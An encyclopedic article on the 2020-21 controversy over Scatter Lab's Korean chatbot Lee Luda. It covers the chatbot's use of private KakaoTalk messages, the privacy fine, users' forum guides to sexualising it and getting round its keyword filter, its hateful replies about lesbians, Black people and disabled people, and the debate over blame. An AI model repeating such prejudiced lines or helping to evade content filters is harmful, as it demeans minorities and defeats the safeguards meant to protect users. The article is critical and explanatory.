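# The Korean AI ethics debate over the chatbot Lee Luda

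## The chatbot and its three weeks online, December 2020 to January 2021

Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) was a Korean chatbot that presented itself as a 20-year-old female university student. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up led by Kim Jong-yoon, released it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The company suspended it within three weeks, after users had shared ways to make it talk sexually, it had insulted lesbians, disabled people and other minorities, and its replies turned out to come from private messages. The debate continued for years. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* traces Korea's nationwide discussion of AI ethics to the affair. Choi and Hong's *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot "Iruda" Case and Its Implications* (2021) calls it the first case to make Korean society aware of problems that had until then seemed vague.

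Luda was a companion chatbot, made for friendly or intimate conversation rather than tasks such as customer service. Its designers gave it a persona with an age, a sex, a height (163 cm), a character and a manner of speech. They also gave it an Instagram page and the stated aim of becoming everyone's first AI friend. The name sounds like the Korean word for "realized", according to The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021). Scatter Lab had worked since 2011 on software that infers feelings from text messages, and investors including SoftBank Ventures and the games company NCSOFT had put about 6.4 billion won (roughly 5 million US dollars) into the company.

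People liked Luda because it chatted like a person. Earlier Korean chatbots mostly answered set questions, but Luda kept up small talk in the slang and abbreviations that young Koreans type, imitated the user's writing style and referred back to things the user had mentioned. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, collected 639 posts from the first eight days of January 2021 on a Luda fan board on the forum site DC Inside. Each post paired a screenshot of a chat with a title. In 150 of the chats the user confided positive feelings or opinions. In 62 posts the user was startled at how human the replies seemed. The researchers labelled another 104 "double-faced" because the user was warm in the chat and mocking in the title, though the three coders agreed least on this label. Because people chose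 which screenshots to show off on the fan board, the proportions may not hold for Luda's users in general.

### From private messages to a reply

The chatbot's training data came from Science of Love, a dating-advice app that Scatter Lab had launched in 2016. Users uploaded conversations from KakaoTalk, Korea's dominant messaging app, and paid for an analysis of how much affection the other person was showing. An older Scatter Lab app, Text At, also analysed the feelings in users' messages. The company received both sides of a private conversation with each upload.

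What Scatter Lab did with the messages is known mainly from an April 2021 decision by the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), Korea's data protection authority, which fined the company. *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, a newspaper report by Jo, describes two uses. Scatter Lab trained its language model on about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users, and the model learned roughly what kind of remark tends to follow another. The company also built a database of responses from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, around one per cent of the whole collection.

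When a user sent Luda a message, the system picked one sentence from the response database and sent it back. Park's *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (2021), a Korean law-journal note on the decision, describes this design, as do Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) and Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. All three report the Commission's findings, so their agreement confirms what the Commission found but is not independent evidence about the software. None explains how the system ranked the candidate sentences. Chatbots of this type usually use a trained model to turn the incoming message and the stored sentences into lists of numbers and look for the best match. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports Scatter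 Lab's remark that its model held data as "vector values", which would fit this method.

Luda sounded natural largely because it replied with sentences that young women had once typed to other people, rather than composing answers word by word as current chatbots do. Scatter Lab added a filter for problem keywords, but Kim conceded that no such filter could catch every inappropriate exchange.

Early coverage, including The Diplomat's, repeatedly claimed that users had "trained" Luda to say vile things. Kim denied this in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021), which quotes him as saying that conversations with users would not go straight into the chatbot's learning. If Kim and the Commission were both right, users could steer Luda towards a particular stored sentence but could not add new ones.

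Press reports disagree about how much text was involved. Lee's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* gives some 100 billion KakaoTalk messages. Almost all other reports give 10 billion, including *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021), which the same newspaper, The Korea Times, published a few days later. The larger figure is almost certainly a translation error. Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, called *eok*, so 10 billion is "100 eok", which is easily mistranslated as 100 billion. The company's 10 billion was rounded up from the 9.4 billion that the Commission later counted. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells of a June 2025 Seoul court judgment, repeats the Commission's figures of 9.4 billion lines and about 600,000 users. That is more than 15,000 lines per user, so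 the unit must be a single line of chat, even where newspapers wrote "conversations".

### Names, addresses and consent

A system that sends stored sentences word for word will also send any personal details they contain. If a woman had sent her boyfriend a friend's name or her own street, and the company's clean-up had missed it, Luda could pass it on to a stranger. Users said this was happening. Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, reported real names, and bank account numbers with the account holders' names. Bu, in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*, also reported detailed addresses. Some users told Bu's paper that when they typed a former partner's pet name, Luda replied in a tone like that partner's. This is hard to assess, since a sentence chosen to fit a pet name would sound intimate whoever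 had written it.

Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that Scatter Lab first said, in its suspension statement, that it had removed names, nicknames and email addresses from the data and deleted all numerals and English text. Deleting numerals would remove phone numbers, but not names or neighbourhoods written in Korean script. That script has no capital letters to mark names, and some names, including Luda, are also ordinary words. Within two days, the company admitted that its filter had missed some names, depending on the context, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021).

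The Commission concluded that during training Scatter Lab had taken no measures to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages. This seems to conflict with the company's account, unless the filtering applied only to the response database. Park notes, however, that removing all such details from free-flowing text is very hard in practice, and that a business may struggle to know how much removal the law requires.

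On 15 January the company also argued that there was no risk of a leak, because the database consisted of separate, independent sentences and the model learned only patterns. Splitting conversations into single sentences makes it much harder to piece together anyone's relationship, but one sentence can still contain a name and an address. The point about patterns applies to the model, whereas Luda's replies came from the database.

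The privacy policies of Science of Love and Text At listed "new service development" among the purposes of data collection, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as consent. The Commission did not accept this as consent, because nobody reading those words could have expected their private messages to be used in a chatbot. It also found that the company had collected the data of about 200,000 children under 14 without a guardian's consent: 120,000 through Science of Love, 48,000 through Text At and 39,000 through Luda itself.

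The other people in these KakaoTalk conversations were in an even worse position, since they had not installed the app themselves. Kim Borami, a lawyer at a Seoul firm, told Yonhap in January 2021 that Scatter Lab had not obtained consent to use third persons' information, and that this could amount to an invasion of privacy. Oh points out that these people had no way to find out what had happened to the messages. The company offered to delete data on request, but this was of little use to people who did not know it held any of theirs.

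KakaoTalk messages also became public through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab posted AI models there along with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. By the Commission's count, these included 22 names without surnames and 34 place names, as well as people's sex and their relationship to each other, such as friend or lover. (The Future of Privacy Forum's English summary describes the place names as "excluding districts and neighborhoods", but Park's Korean text, which is the better guide, says they were the names of districts and neighbourhoods.) Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* gives the company's own description of the data as 100 chat sessions with about 1,700 sentences, which it had extracted for internal testing and whose real names an automatic filter had only partly removed. A first name and a neighbourhood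 will seldom identify anyone to a stranger but may well do so to a colleague or a former partner, and the Commission held that the file contained information that could identify particular people.

### The timeline

Choi and Hong, who work at a state-funded electronics research institute, give the fullest chronology. The table adds a few dates from the newspapers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | Scatter Lab begins a trial of Luda with 1,500 testers. |
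| 23 December 2020 | Scatter Lab opens Luda to the public on Facebook Messenger. |
| 30 December 2020 | A post sexualising Luda appears on the forum Arca.live. |
| 8 January 2021 | Kim Jong-yoon responds on the company's blog that he had expected sexual harassment of the chatbot and that filters could not block all of it. |
| 10 January 2021 | Newspapers report protests by Science of Love users and a hashtag campaign to stop the service. |
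| 11 January 2021 | Scatter Lab apologises for Luda's discriminatory remarks and announces a suspension; the PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency start looking into the company. |
| 12 January 2021 | The suspension takes effect. |
| 13 January 2021 | Investigators visit Scatter Lab's office; late that evening the company apologises to users and admits the GitHub exposure. |
| 15 January 2021 | Scatter Lab announces that it will destroy Luda's database and dialogue model once the investigation ends. |

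The suspension was announced on 11 January and took effect on 12 January, so sources differ on its date. The Diplomat dates the launch to 22 December, which looks like an error. The deletion promise the company made on 15 January did not cover the original Science of Love and Text At logs, which it would delete only for users who asked.

User counts vary more widely, mostly because they come from different moments. Choi reports over 320,000 users as of early January, some 210,000 of them active each day, and 70 million "conversations". Oh reports 350,000 users and 80 million conversations, which must date from about the same time. Both sets of figures work out to well over 200 conversations per user in at most a couple of weeks, so the company was probably counting single messages. On 11 January, Hwang reported more than 400,000 users in *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service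 Suspension"*. Two days later Yonhap reported more than 750,000, and Choi and Hong put the three-week total at about 800,000. Luda can hardly have gained 350,000 users in two days, especially as it was already shutting down on one of them, so Hwang was probably repeating an older count. The usual figure for the whole run, 750,000, is the safest to use. Choi reports that 85 per cent of users were teenagers and 12 per cent were in their twenties.

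The press largely ignored Luda for most of this time. Choi and Hong collected articles about the chatbot from Naver, Korea's main news portal, and found six from the start of the trial in June 2020 up to 7 January 2021, then 340 from the next five days. They sorted the 340 by main topic: 61 dealt with sexual harassment of the chatbot, 81 with its discriminatory answers, 112 with private messages being used without consent or leaked, and 86 with the suspension. Privacy was the last complaint to surface, but it had the largest share of the coverage by the time Luda went offline. Over the following three days, more than half of all articles concerned the fate of the data.

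The timing intensified the reaction to the affair. The government had made AI a national industrial priority and had drawn up its first ethical standards for the technology the same month Luda launched. Korea had also recently experienced the #MeToo movement and the "Nth Room" case, in which men running chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram coerced women and girls into making sexual images and sold access to the images. The Diplomat observed that many Koreans could not separate this history from attempts to turn a chatbot with a young woman's persona into a "sex slave".

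## Harassment and the choice of a young woman's persona

The first dispute over Luda concerned how some of its users treated it. On 30 December 2020, a week after the launch, someone posted on Arca.live, a mostly male Korean forum, about sexualising the chatbot. More posts followed. Oh describes guides by members on getting sexual replies from Luda, with screenshots of their own chats as proof, and The Korea Herald reports that some posts were titled as guides to making it a "sex slave". Some users looked for ways round Luda's keyword filter.

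Few people outside the forum noticed the posts for about a week, but by 8 January they had become a public controversy. Choi reports in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* that users were calling Luda degrading names for women and asking one another how far it would go.

Kim Jong-yoon wrote on the company's blog that day that he had expected the controversy, because experience with earlier services had made clear that people would talk to an AI in socially unacceptable ways. According to The Korea Herald, he added that it made no big difference whether the user was a man or a woman, or whether the AI was male or female. The company planned to train the chatbot on the hostile messages, with human labellers marking which remarks were acceptable, and to have first results by the end of March. Three days later, before it had carried out this plan, the company announced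 the suspension.

Scatter Lab could have checked Kim's claim about the chatbot's sex against its own logs, but The Korea Herald reports no figures. Even if people do insult male and female chatbots equally often, that would not answer critics who objected to men sharing instructions for degrading a young woman. Kim's admission that he had expected harassment also worked against the company. If it foresaw harassment and still gave the chatbot the looks and manner of a 20-year-old woman, it could not easily treat the result as bad luck.

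Oh faults Scatter Lab for not changing the conversation software until users pointed out hate speech. Kim said that staff kept adding words the filter had missed. Both accounts can be true, because a longer list of banned words does not change how a chatbot picks its replies.

### Whether anyone can harass a chatbot

Some people on Arca.live asked whether there was anything to complain about. One side argued that chatbots are lifeless algorithms with no real existence, so human laws cannot apply to them. The other side replied that a chatbot with at least some intelligence deserves the same dignity and rights as a human being. Oh recounts this dispute, citing a 2022 article by H. Sohn in the journal *Gender and Culture*.

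The first side had the stronger argument about Luda itself. Scatter Lab's blog, quoted in *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, described an algorithm that finds the best response for the context, and the Commission later found that the responses were stored sentences. A program that looks up sentences gives no reason to think that anything hurts it. Intelligence is also an odd basis for dignity. A newborn baby can hardly reason but has a full claim to protection, and nobody owes a chess program courtesy for its narrow intelligence. Many philosophers would ask instead whether Luda could suffer, but in Oh's account Luda's defenders on the forum did not reach that question.

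There may still have been a victim. Luda's replies were sentences that women in their twenties had typed on KakaoTalk, presumably often to boyfriends. A forum member who coaxed an intimate reply out of the chatbot and posted the screenshot may well have been showing strangers a real woman's private words. Most members probably did not know this when the argument began, since newspapers did not report the protests over the messages until 10 January.

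Oh thinks that before taking up the forum's question of whether to treat Luda as human, people should ask why a company made it look and talk like a young woman.

### The argument from habit

Even people who grant that Luda felt nothing can object to the posts, out of worry that men who practise contempt on an imitation woman get used to it and that those who watch them learn that it is acceptable. Leif-Eric Easley, a professor of international studies at Ewha, a women's university in Seoul, made a similar argument in DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021). He called sexism endemic in Korean society and said that "the proliferation and manipulation of female digital characters and deepfakes" could further enable it.

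Easley discussed Luda together with deepfake pornography, but the two are better kept apart. Deepfake pornography puts a real woman's face on sexual images, so it has an identifiable victim. By 22 January 2021, more than 375,000 people had signed a petition asking the president's office to act against it. Luda did not have a real person's face, so the argument about Luda depends on the claim about habits and attitudes, for which Easley gave no data.

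Users have also abused chatbots outside Korea. *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) describes users of Replika, an American companion chatbot, who set it up as a romantic partner, abused it and boasted about this on Reddit. Belshaw's blog post *Abusing AI girlfriends* speculates that abusing a bot might reinforce a person's worst habits and spill over into relationships with people, or that it might serve as an outlet.

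Belshaw also finds it unsurprising that people who abuse others do so in virtual worlds too. If so, a survey showing that chatbot abusers treat women badly would not establish that abusing chatbots leads to the bad treatment, which may have come first. A useful study would have to follow people over time, or randomly assign them to a chatbot that either tolerates abuse or objects to it.

The part of the argument about onlookers is easier to support because the posts were public. Whatever a chatbot feels, a man who posts degrading comments about a young woman does so in front of other people, some of whom may be women. Some of the mockery may also have been for show, like the "double-faced" posts that Cho, Kim and colleagues identified on a different Luda board.

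Oh connects the guides to a longer history of sexual abuse on the Korean internet, including the Nth Room case and Sora.net, a website where users shared sexual images of women without their consent. The people who ran these operations went to prison, but Oh notes that prosecutors have rarely pursued ordinary users who exchanged the material. In Oh's account, Korean forums remained places where a guide to abusing Luda could circulate freely. This reading is plausible, but it does not show whether Luda made anyone's attitudes worse.

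Luda's users were also very young, which The Korea Times' editorial *Chatbot controversy* said had made the issue more serious. In *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* (Shim, 2021), an elementary school teacher in Seoul suggested that homes and schools had failed to teach pupils sexual values. The Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, a non-governmental group, called for the service to be suspended but said that consumers had duties too. Its statement, reported in Asia Economy's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy*, mentioned sexual objectification and harassment when discussing those duties. Scatter Lab reported that 85 per cent of all users were teenagers, but this figure does not show how old the people posting on Arca.live were.

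Designers also have some influence over the lesson, because they decide how a chatbot answers abuse. Oh draws on *I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 report for UNESCO named after a reply that Apple's voice assistant Siri used to give to a sexual insult. According to the report, a female-sounding assistant that answers so meekly gives the impression of a woman who tolerates or even invites harassment.

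Changing how a female chatbot answers harassment can provoke people. Beatrys and Peruzzo (2025), in *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?*, analysed comments on a Brazilian bank's advertising campaign in which its female virtual assistant talked back to offensive users. The campaign met a widespread backlash, and the researchers found resistance both to the anti-harassment message and to a female assistant that was no longer subservient. Some people evidently want a female machine to stay meek, but the study was not designed to measure how using one affects them.

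Both arguments, from the machine's dignity and from human habit, came back in October 2026, after the American AI company Anthropic announced that from 12 November it would ban extreme and persistent abuse of its model Claude. *AI 의인화 괜찮나* ("Is it all right to humanise AI?") (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports the dispute in Korea. Anthropic says that nobody yet knows whether AI can suffer and that the possibility is hard to rule out. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, objects that a model taught to think it may deserve welfare will be much harder to control or switch off.

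Park Hyung-bin, a professor of ethics education at Seoul National University of Education, told Kim Dong-won that an AI's ability to express pain does not show that it feels any. Park also separated courtesy towards AI from the claim that AI has a right to welfare, and looked to people's own language habits and to education for reasons to limit rudeness. This is close to the objection that critics raised over Luda, which the article never mentions. But Park was talking about manners in general, whereas the critics in 2021 were worried about contempt for women.

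### The company's reasons for a female Luda

Scatter Lab's executives defended the persona in slightly different ways. On 8 January Kim wrote that the company was considering both male and female chatbots and that the female one "simply came out first" because of the development schedule. Yaeji Choi, the chief product officer, gave a fuller explanation in a broadcast interview that Oh quotes. She said the team had considered both sexes, but most of its members were women and thought they would be better at creating a female character. They also expected the main audience to be teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties.

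The developers said on the radio that they had hoped Luda would be a best friend who eased women's loneliness, according to *인간의 가장 친한 친구, ‘이루다’* ("Humanity's best friend, Luda"), a column by Koo Jung-hwa (2021) in the magazine *Art in Culture*.

This defence has some merit. A lonely student may well prefer to chat with someone like herself, and women who invent a female character are not necessarily catering to men. Some users were plainly fond of Luda. The company later counted more than 30,000 likes and 10,000 comments on its Facebook page around Luda's birthday in June 2021, five months after the shutdown.

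It is harder to tell whether Luda reached its intended audience. So many users were teenagers that women in their twenties and thirties could have made up at most 15 per cent, and the company's figures do not separate girls from boys.

Oh also doubts the point about the team, because the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the company's engineers are men. This need not contradict Yaeji Choi if women created the character and men wrote most of the software. Koo Jung-hwa, describing the radio interview, reports only that a considerable number of the developers were women, not that most were.

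Jeon Chi-hyung, a professor of science and technology policy at the research university KAIST, did not think a mostly female team would have settled the matter. At a forum held by the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family in April 2021, which Han reports in *To Prevent a Second Lee Luda... Need to Address Data Bias*, he said that things do not change simply because women developers take part. Change depends on whether the organisation takes women's views seriously, he said. His KAIST colleague Choi Moon-jung presented figures showing that women made up only 17.8 per cent of workers in the software industry, 19.1 per cent of software professionals at companies in the AI business and 7.1 per cent of the faculty at AI graduate schools.

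### Feminist criticism of the design

Oh considers the company's motives less important than what it built. The persona was the most visible of several decisions that pushed Luda towards the same feminine role. Scatter Lab also filtered its data to suit the persona. Its later ethics checklist describes removing material that clearly did not fit a "female college student", such as talk of professional work or of military service, which Korea requires only of men.

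Luda's training messages came from a dating-advice app, and Oh concludes that Luda reproduced the way young heterosexual women behave towards men they are romantically interested in. The company presented Luda as everyone's friend, but much of its language came from girlfriends' messages. Oh thinks this helps to explain how Luda responded to sexual requests.

The point about romantic messages is the most convincing of these, and it fits the Commission's findings on the response database. Koo Jung-hwa had noted in a February 2021 column that the developers wanted a best friend for lonely women but gave it messages between couples. Koo held them responsible for making a young woman's persona so easy to harass. An editor's note to the column added that Luda's narrow waist, big eyes, flushed cheeks and heavy make-up repeated a stereotype of women.

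The filtering is weaker evidence than Oh suggests. Any chatbot presented as a female student will seem broken if it talks about having served in the army, and a male persona would have needed its own filter. Still, someone had to decide what a female student talks about, and that decision shaped the character as much as the drawing did.

Oh used close reading, a method from the humanities. Oh translated the checklist and Scatter Lab's other public statements and went through them line by line to identify their assumptions and omissions. This works well for studying how a company presents itself. Oh found, for instance, that in the checklist Scatter Lab addressed sexual harassment in one vague sentence and otherwise treated the affair as an engineering problem, without reconsidering the persona.

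Close reading cannot establish what caused the harassment. Oh had no access to the data behind Luda and acknowledges not knowing whether the original conversations were abusive or sexually explicit. The study also covers only one chatbot, with no male version for comparison. Oh asks whether things would have gone differently if Luda had been a man. Kim had in effect said they would not have, and a trial of the male chatbot he was considering could have tested both views.

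Other scholars see a larger role for users in shaping Luda. *Questioning Anthropomorphism as an AI Techno-myth* (2023), a Korean article on how people came to treat Luda as human, distinguishes three steps: giving it a persona, sexually objectifying it and talking about it as a child. The third includes Kim's remark, which Oh also criticises, that Luda was a young child who had not yet learned manners. The article argues that developers' intentions alone cannot explain the result, because users and regulators also contributed. On Arca.live, for example, members who insisted that Luda was only an algorithm belonged to a forum where interest in Luda depended on it seeming like a young woman.

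In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Intimacies*, Parke (2025) also favours feminist approaches that regard AI systems as made jointly by developers and users. Parke links the young female companion to misogyny and to companies' habit of treating intimate data as raw material. Parke proposes that companies be required to be transparent and obtain consent, and that abusive users be moderated. This goes further than Oh, who concentrates on the company, and the moderation would have applied directly to the people sharing the guides.

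The critics also differ over how much better data and hiring could achieve. At the ministry's forum, Choi Moon-jung called for less biased Korean datasets and more women in AI jobs. Lee Hee-eun, a media scholar at Chosun University, argues in *데이터화 사회에 여성은 존재하는가?* ("Do women exist in a datafied society?", 2021) that balancing the data and correcting errors cannot by themselves solve a social problem. The paper is about algorithms in general and cites research which found that giving smart speakers women's voices makes existing power relations between the sexes seem natural. In Luda's case, Scatter Lab would still have had to choose the character's sex, age and looks even with a perfectly balanced set of messages.

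## Prejudiced answers and the argument over blame

By 9 January 2021 the dispute over how people treated Luda had widened, because users were also posting screenshots in which it insulted minorities. Bu gives the best-known examples in *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*. Luda called lesbians "disgusting" and "creepy", and replied that Black people looked creepy too. It described the subway seats reserved for pregnant women as disgusting. When a user asked what happens if someone is disabled, it answered that they had no choice but to die.

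These answers put Scatter Lab in a harder position. On 8 January Kim Jong-yoon had been explaining some users' bad behaviour, but now the company's own product was causing offence, sometimes in reply to ordinary questions. The next day Lee Jae-woong, who founded the web portal Daum and later ran the car-sharing company Socar, posted one of the screenshots and called for the service to stop. When Scatter Lab announced the suspension two days later, it said that the remarks did not represent its values. Oh, however, thinks the complaints about private messages finally led the company to suspend the service.

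### How a hostile sentence reached the user

Luda's replies were stored lines that young women had written. Suppose a user types "What do you think of lesbians?" The system scores each stored line on how well it would follow the question. "I've never thought about it" might get 0.6, and "ugh, I really hate that, it's creepy" might get 0.7, so Luda sends the second line. These scores are invented, since Scatter Lab never published its ranking method. An emotional line may well score higher than an indifferent one because it fits a question about feelings better.

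A keyword filter would not help much here. "Hate" and "creepy" are ordinary words, and blocking them would also block harmless remarks, such as complaints about cockroaches. Blocking "lesbian" would treat the name of a group of people as an obscenity.

The line Luda selected may not have been about lesbians when its author wrote it. Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, and the company had cut the conversations into separate lines. In the exchange that Lee Jae-woong posted, as Choi reports it, Luda said that it really hated "that", and the word "homosexuality" appears only as an explanation in brackets. The woman who typed the line may have been talking about homosexuality, or about something else, such as a horror film. If she meant a film, the stored sentence was harmless and became an insult only when the system matched it to the user's message.

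The user in that exchange had asked Luda why it disliked lesbians. The question invites a hostile answer, although it also suggests that Luda had already said something hostile earlier in the chat. Users could steer a conversation this way, by accident or on purpose, and the effect would end with that conversation. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how people experiment with chatbots and show off the results online. The screenshots therefore prove that Luda could give these answers, but not how often it did.

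### Whether users taught Luda its prejudices

Many journalists described users' messages as changing the chatbot for everybody, a more lasting effect than steering. DW, much like The Diplomat, wrote that users had "effectively hijacked" Luda. One headline in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, describes the chatbot as "learning" to talk like a racist. In Korean research, *Unethical Expressions in Messenger Talks for Interactive Artificial Intelligence* (Go, Nam and Song, 2022) gives the same account, stating without a citation that Luda absorbed the unethical expressions its users typed and had to close for that reason.

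All these accounts draw on a comparison with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from the people who talked to it and released on Twitter in March 2016. Users fed it racist and misogynistic material, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

Luda did not work like this. Kim had denied that it would "immediately" learn from conversations with users, and he thought that Tay had failed because it learned directly from its users. He had an obvious reason to play down the resemblance, but by denying it he also gave up an excuse, since a company whose users had corrupted its chatbot could have presented itself as their victim. According to Park's summary, the Personal Information Protection Commission traced the stored sentences to KakaoTalk conversations, which supports Kim's denial. The Commission was investigating privacy, not how Luda learned, but the newspapers that wrote of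 "training" offered no evidence against its account or Kim's.

Oh also concludes that Luda did not learn after its release, but one of the arguments is weak. Oh reasons that hate speech appeared within days, which seems too soon for users to have caused it, but users got Tay to produce hate speech in less than a day.

The word "immediately" in Kim's denial matters because the company planned to train Luda on hostile messages later. Kim argued that this would help Luda recognise bad language instead of blindly repeating it, but Luda was suspended before that training took place.

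Some users probably believed they were training Luda. It adapted its style to each user, so it would have seemed changed after an hour of coaxing, but the next person to open a chat would still have received replies drawn from the same stored sentences.

### The case against the provider

On 9 January Lee Jae-woong wrote that Scatter Lab, which had offered a service that fell short of social consensus, was a bigger problem than the users who abused the chatbot. He accepted that AI is imperfect and reflects the society around it, but he thought it unacceptable to blame the software or the training data, because biased data can be corrected.

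The next day he added that AI is not neutral, because people design it, select its data and decide how it learns. He proposed suspending Luda until it passed at least a minimum test for discrimination and hate. He also criticized the company for giving Luda the persona of a 20-year-old woman, whom he thought users were likely to harass. According to Lee's report in The Korea Times, he hoped the affair would also lead to a review of AI in hiring and news recommendation.

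The problem with Lee Jae-woong's argument is its appeal to consensus. He pointed to an anti-discrimination bill proposed by Justice Party lawmaker Jang Hye-young, but it had not become law. Oh, writing four years later, notes that Korea had no comprehensive anti-discrimination law and no agreement on what counts as discrimination. A company asked to test for "socially agreed" hatred could reasonably object that it was unclear what society had agreed on. This matters for jokes and clumsy opinions, but much less for a chatbot that says disabled people have no choice but to die.

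On 11 January, the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association similarly demanded that Scatter Lab suspend Luda and relaunch it only after applying AI ethics guidelines. According to Asia Economy, the association attributed the answers about homosexuality and disability to poor cleaning and selection of the data.

Its chairman, Jeon Chang-bae, told The Korea Times that the company was fundamentally responsible for launching an ill-prepared service. He said deep learning gives unpredictable results, so the developers should have run enough simulations and trials first. Scatter Lab had run a six-month trial with 1,500 people. Either these testers never asked about minorities, or the company heard about the answers and launched anyway, and the press coverage doesn't establish which. Either way, more testing of the same kind might not have helped. Somebody needed to spend an afternoon going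 through a list of minorities and asking Luda about each one.

### A child still learning

Kim's explanation was that Luda was young. In the statement announcing the suspension, he compared the chatbot to a child who had just begun talking with people. In another interview, he said it had never learned what is disrespectful in which context. Oh points out that older people use his Korean word for "disrespectful", *beoreut-eopda*, almost exclusively about the young, especially children. Oh objects that the comparison passes off a failure as an early mistake and spreads responsibility over everyone who talked to the chatbot.

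The comparison also conflicts with Kim's other statements. A child picks up manners from the people it meets, but Kim had just assured the public that Luda was not learning directly from its users. Its sentences were not childish either, since adult women had written them. Even if the comparison holds, parents usually have to answer for what a small child does, and few would let one talk to 750,000 strangers, as Luda did.

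Kim was right that no developer can foresee every offensive exchange, and some faults only show up in use. That is a good reason to release a chatbot to a few thousand people at a time, but it does not explain why Luda stayed online for everyone while the company prepared a fix due in March.

### Abusive users and a prejudiced society

The people journalists quoted seldom put all the blame on users. That idea came mostly from the journalists themselves, who wrote of users training and hijacking the chatbot. Jeon blamed the company, but he also wanted schools to teach young people about the misuse of technology, partly because many of them would become developers.

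Users who looked for ways round the keyword filter were responsible for what they did with Luda, but their behavior explains the sexual conversations better than the prejudiced answers. Asking a chatbot what it thinks of Black people is not abuse, and a lesbian student might have asked about lesbians just to find out whether Luda was safe to talk to. Even with Tay, where users had supplied the hatred, Microsoft's research vice-president, Peter Lee, said the company took full responsibility for failing to foresee it.

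Namgung Whon (also spelled Hoon), then head of Kakao Games, wrote on Facebook on 11 January that Luda had "merely exposed the hatred and discrimination" of the current generation, as Bu reports in *Kakao Games' Namgung Hoon on AI 'Iruda' Controversy*. If anyone should reflect on this, he argued, it was society and not the AI. He would not have accepted prejudiced answers from an AI teacher or counsellor, but Luda was a character who had learned from the conversations of people in their teens and twenties. He applauded the company for launching it and worried that regulation would stifle innovation.

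Go and colleagues provide some support for the idea that Luda mirrored society, although they are wrong about how it learned. They searched a collection of private messenger chats, about 1.4 million words in total, that the National Institute of Korean Language had built in 2019, and found 3,044 unethical expressions. Of these, 2,769 were swearing and 172 were hateful or discriminatory, mostly about nationality, race or gender. None of the discriminatory remarks was aimed at the other person in the chat. People were talking about outsiders to friends much like themselves, and the researchers think the speakers often did not notice that they were being offensive.

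That comes to roughly one discriminatory expression per 8,000 words. If the lines in Luda's database averaged three words and women used such expressions at about the same rate when writing to their boyfriends, the database would have held more than 35,000 of them. This is only a rough guess, but even a tiny share of prejudiced messages can matter, because the chatbot could select the same remark as its reply every time somebody raised the subject.

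It also weakens a doubt that Oh raises. Conversations between heterosexual couples did not have to be filled with hatred of homosexuality for Luda to give prejudiced answers. Oh finds it hard to argue that they were, and concludes that blaming either the developers or the users is complicated.

Namgung's argument fails because it treats Luda as a plain reflection. Scatter Lab chose whose messages to use and removed talk that did not suit a female student. Since it could filter messages to keep the character consistent, it could also have tried to filter out contempt. The company also changed the audience for the messages. If a woman said something nasty about strangers to her boyfriend, only he heard it, but Luda could repeat it to those strangers.

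His distinction between a teacher and a friend is more reasonable, because people expect friends to have opinions and novelists often write bigoted characters. But Scatter Lab had not intended to create a bigoted character, and it advertised Luda as everyone's first AI friend, which would include disabled people and lesbians.

Lee Jae-woong and Namgung agreed that Luda reflected Korean society but disagreed about who had to act. Lee Jae-woong had the better answer, because Scatter Lab could switch Luda off in a day, while changing the attitudes of a generation takes decades.

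It is unknown how much prejudice the women's messages contained. Scatter Lab never published them, with good reason, since they were private, and Koo reports that it promised to destroy the database. Nobody outside the company can now trace an offensive answer back to the line it came from, or check whether that line was about a minority at all. This secrecy is a reason for caution in judging the women who wrote the messages. Oh treats it as a reason for caution in blaming the developers, but they had the database and could have tested the answers drawn from it.

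### Korean datasets after Luda

Lee Jae-woong's minimum test would have been hard to build in January 2021 because there was little Korean material to use. Park, Na and Park (2021), in *A New Dataset for Korean Toxic Comment Detection*, name the Luda controversy as the reason for their work. They knew of only one public Korean dataset for detecting hate speech, a set of comments on entertainment news.

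Their own dataset has 100,000 samples. Most came from unlabelled comments in the older collection, and the researchers added comments on religious and LGBT news, along with posts from the forums DC Inside and Ilbe. Two paid workers scored each sentence from 0 to 4 on thirteen labels. Five cover swearing, insults, violence or threats, obscenity and the encouragement of crime. The other eight cover hatred based on gender, age, race or origin, sexual orientation, disability, religion, politics and anything else. The example given for sexual orientation, a comment that homosexuality is creepy, resembles Luda's remarks.

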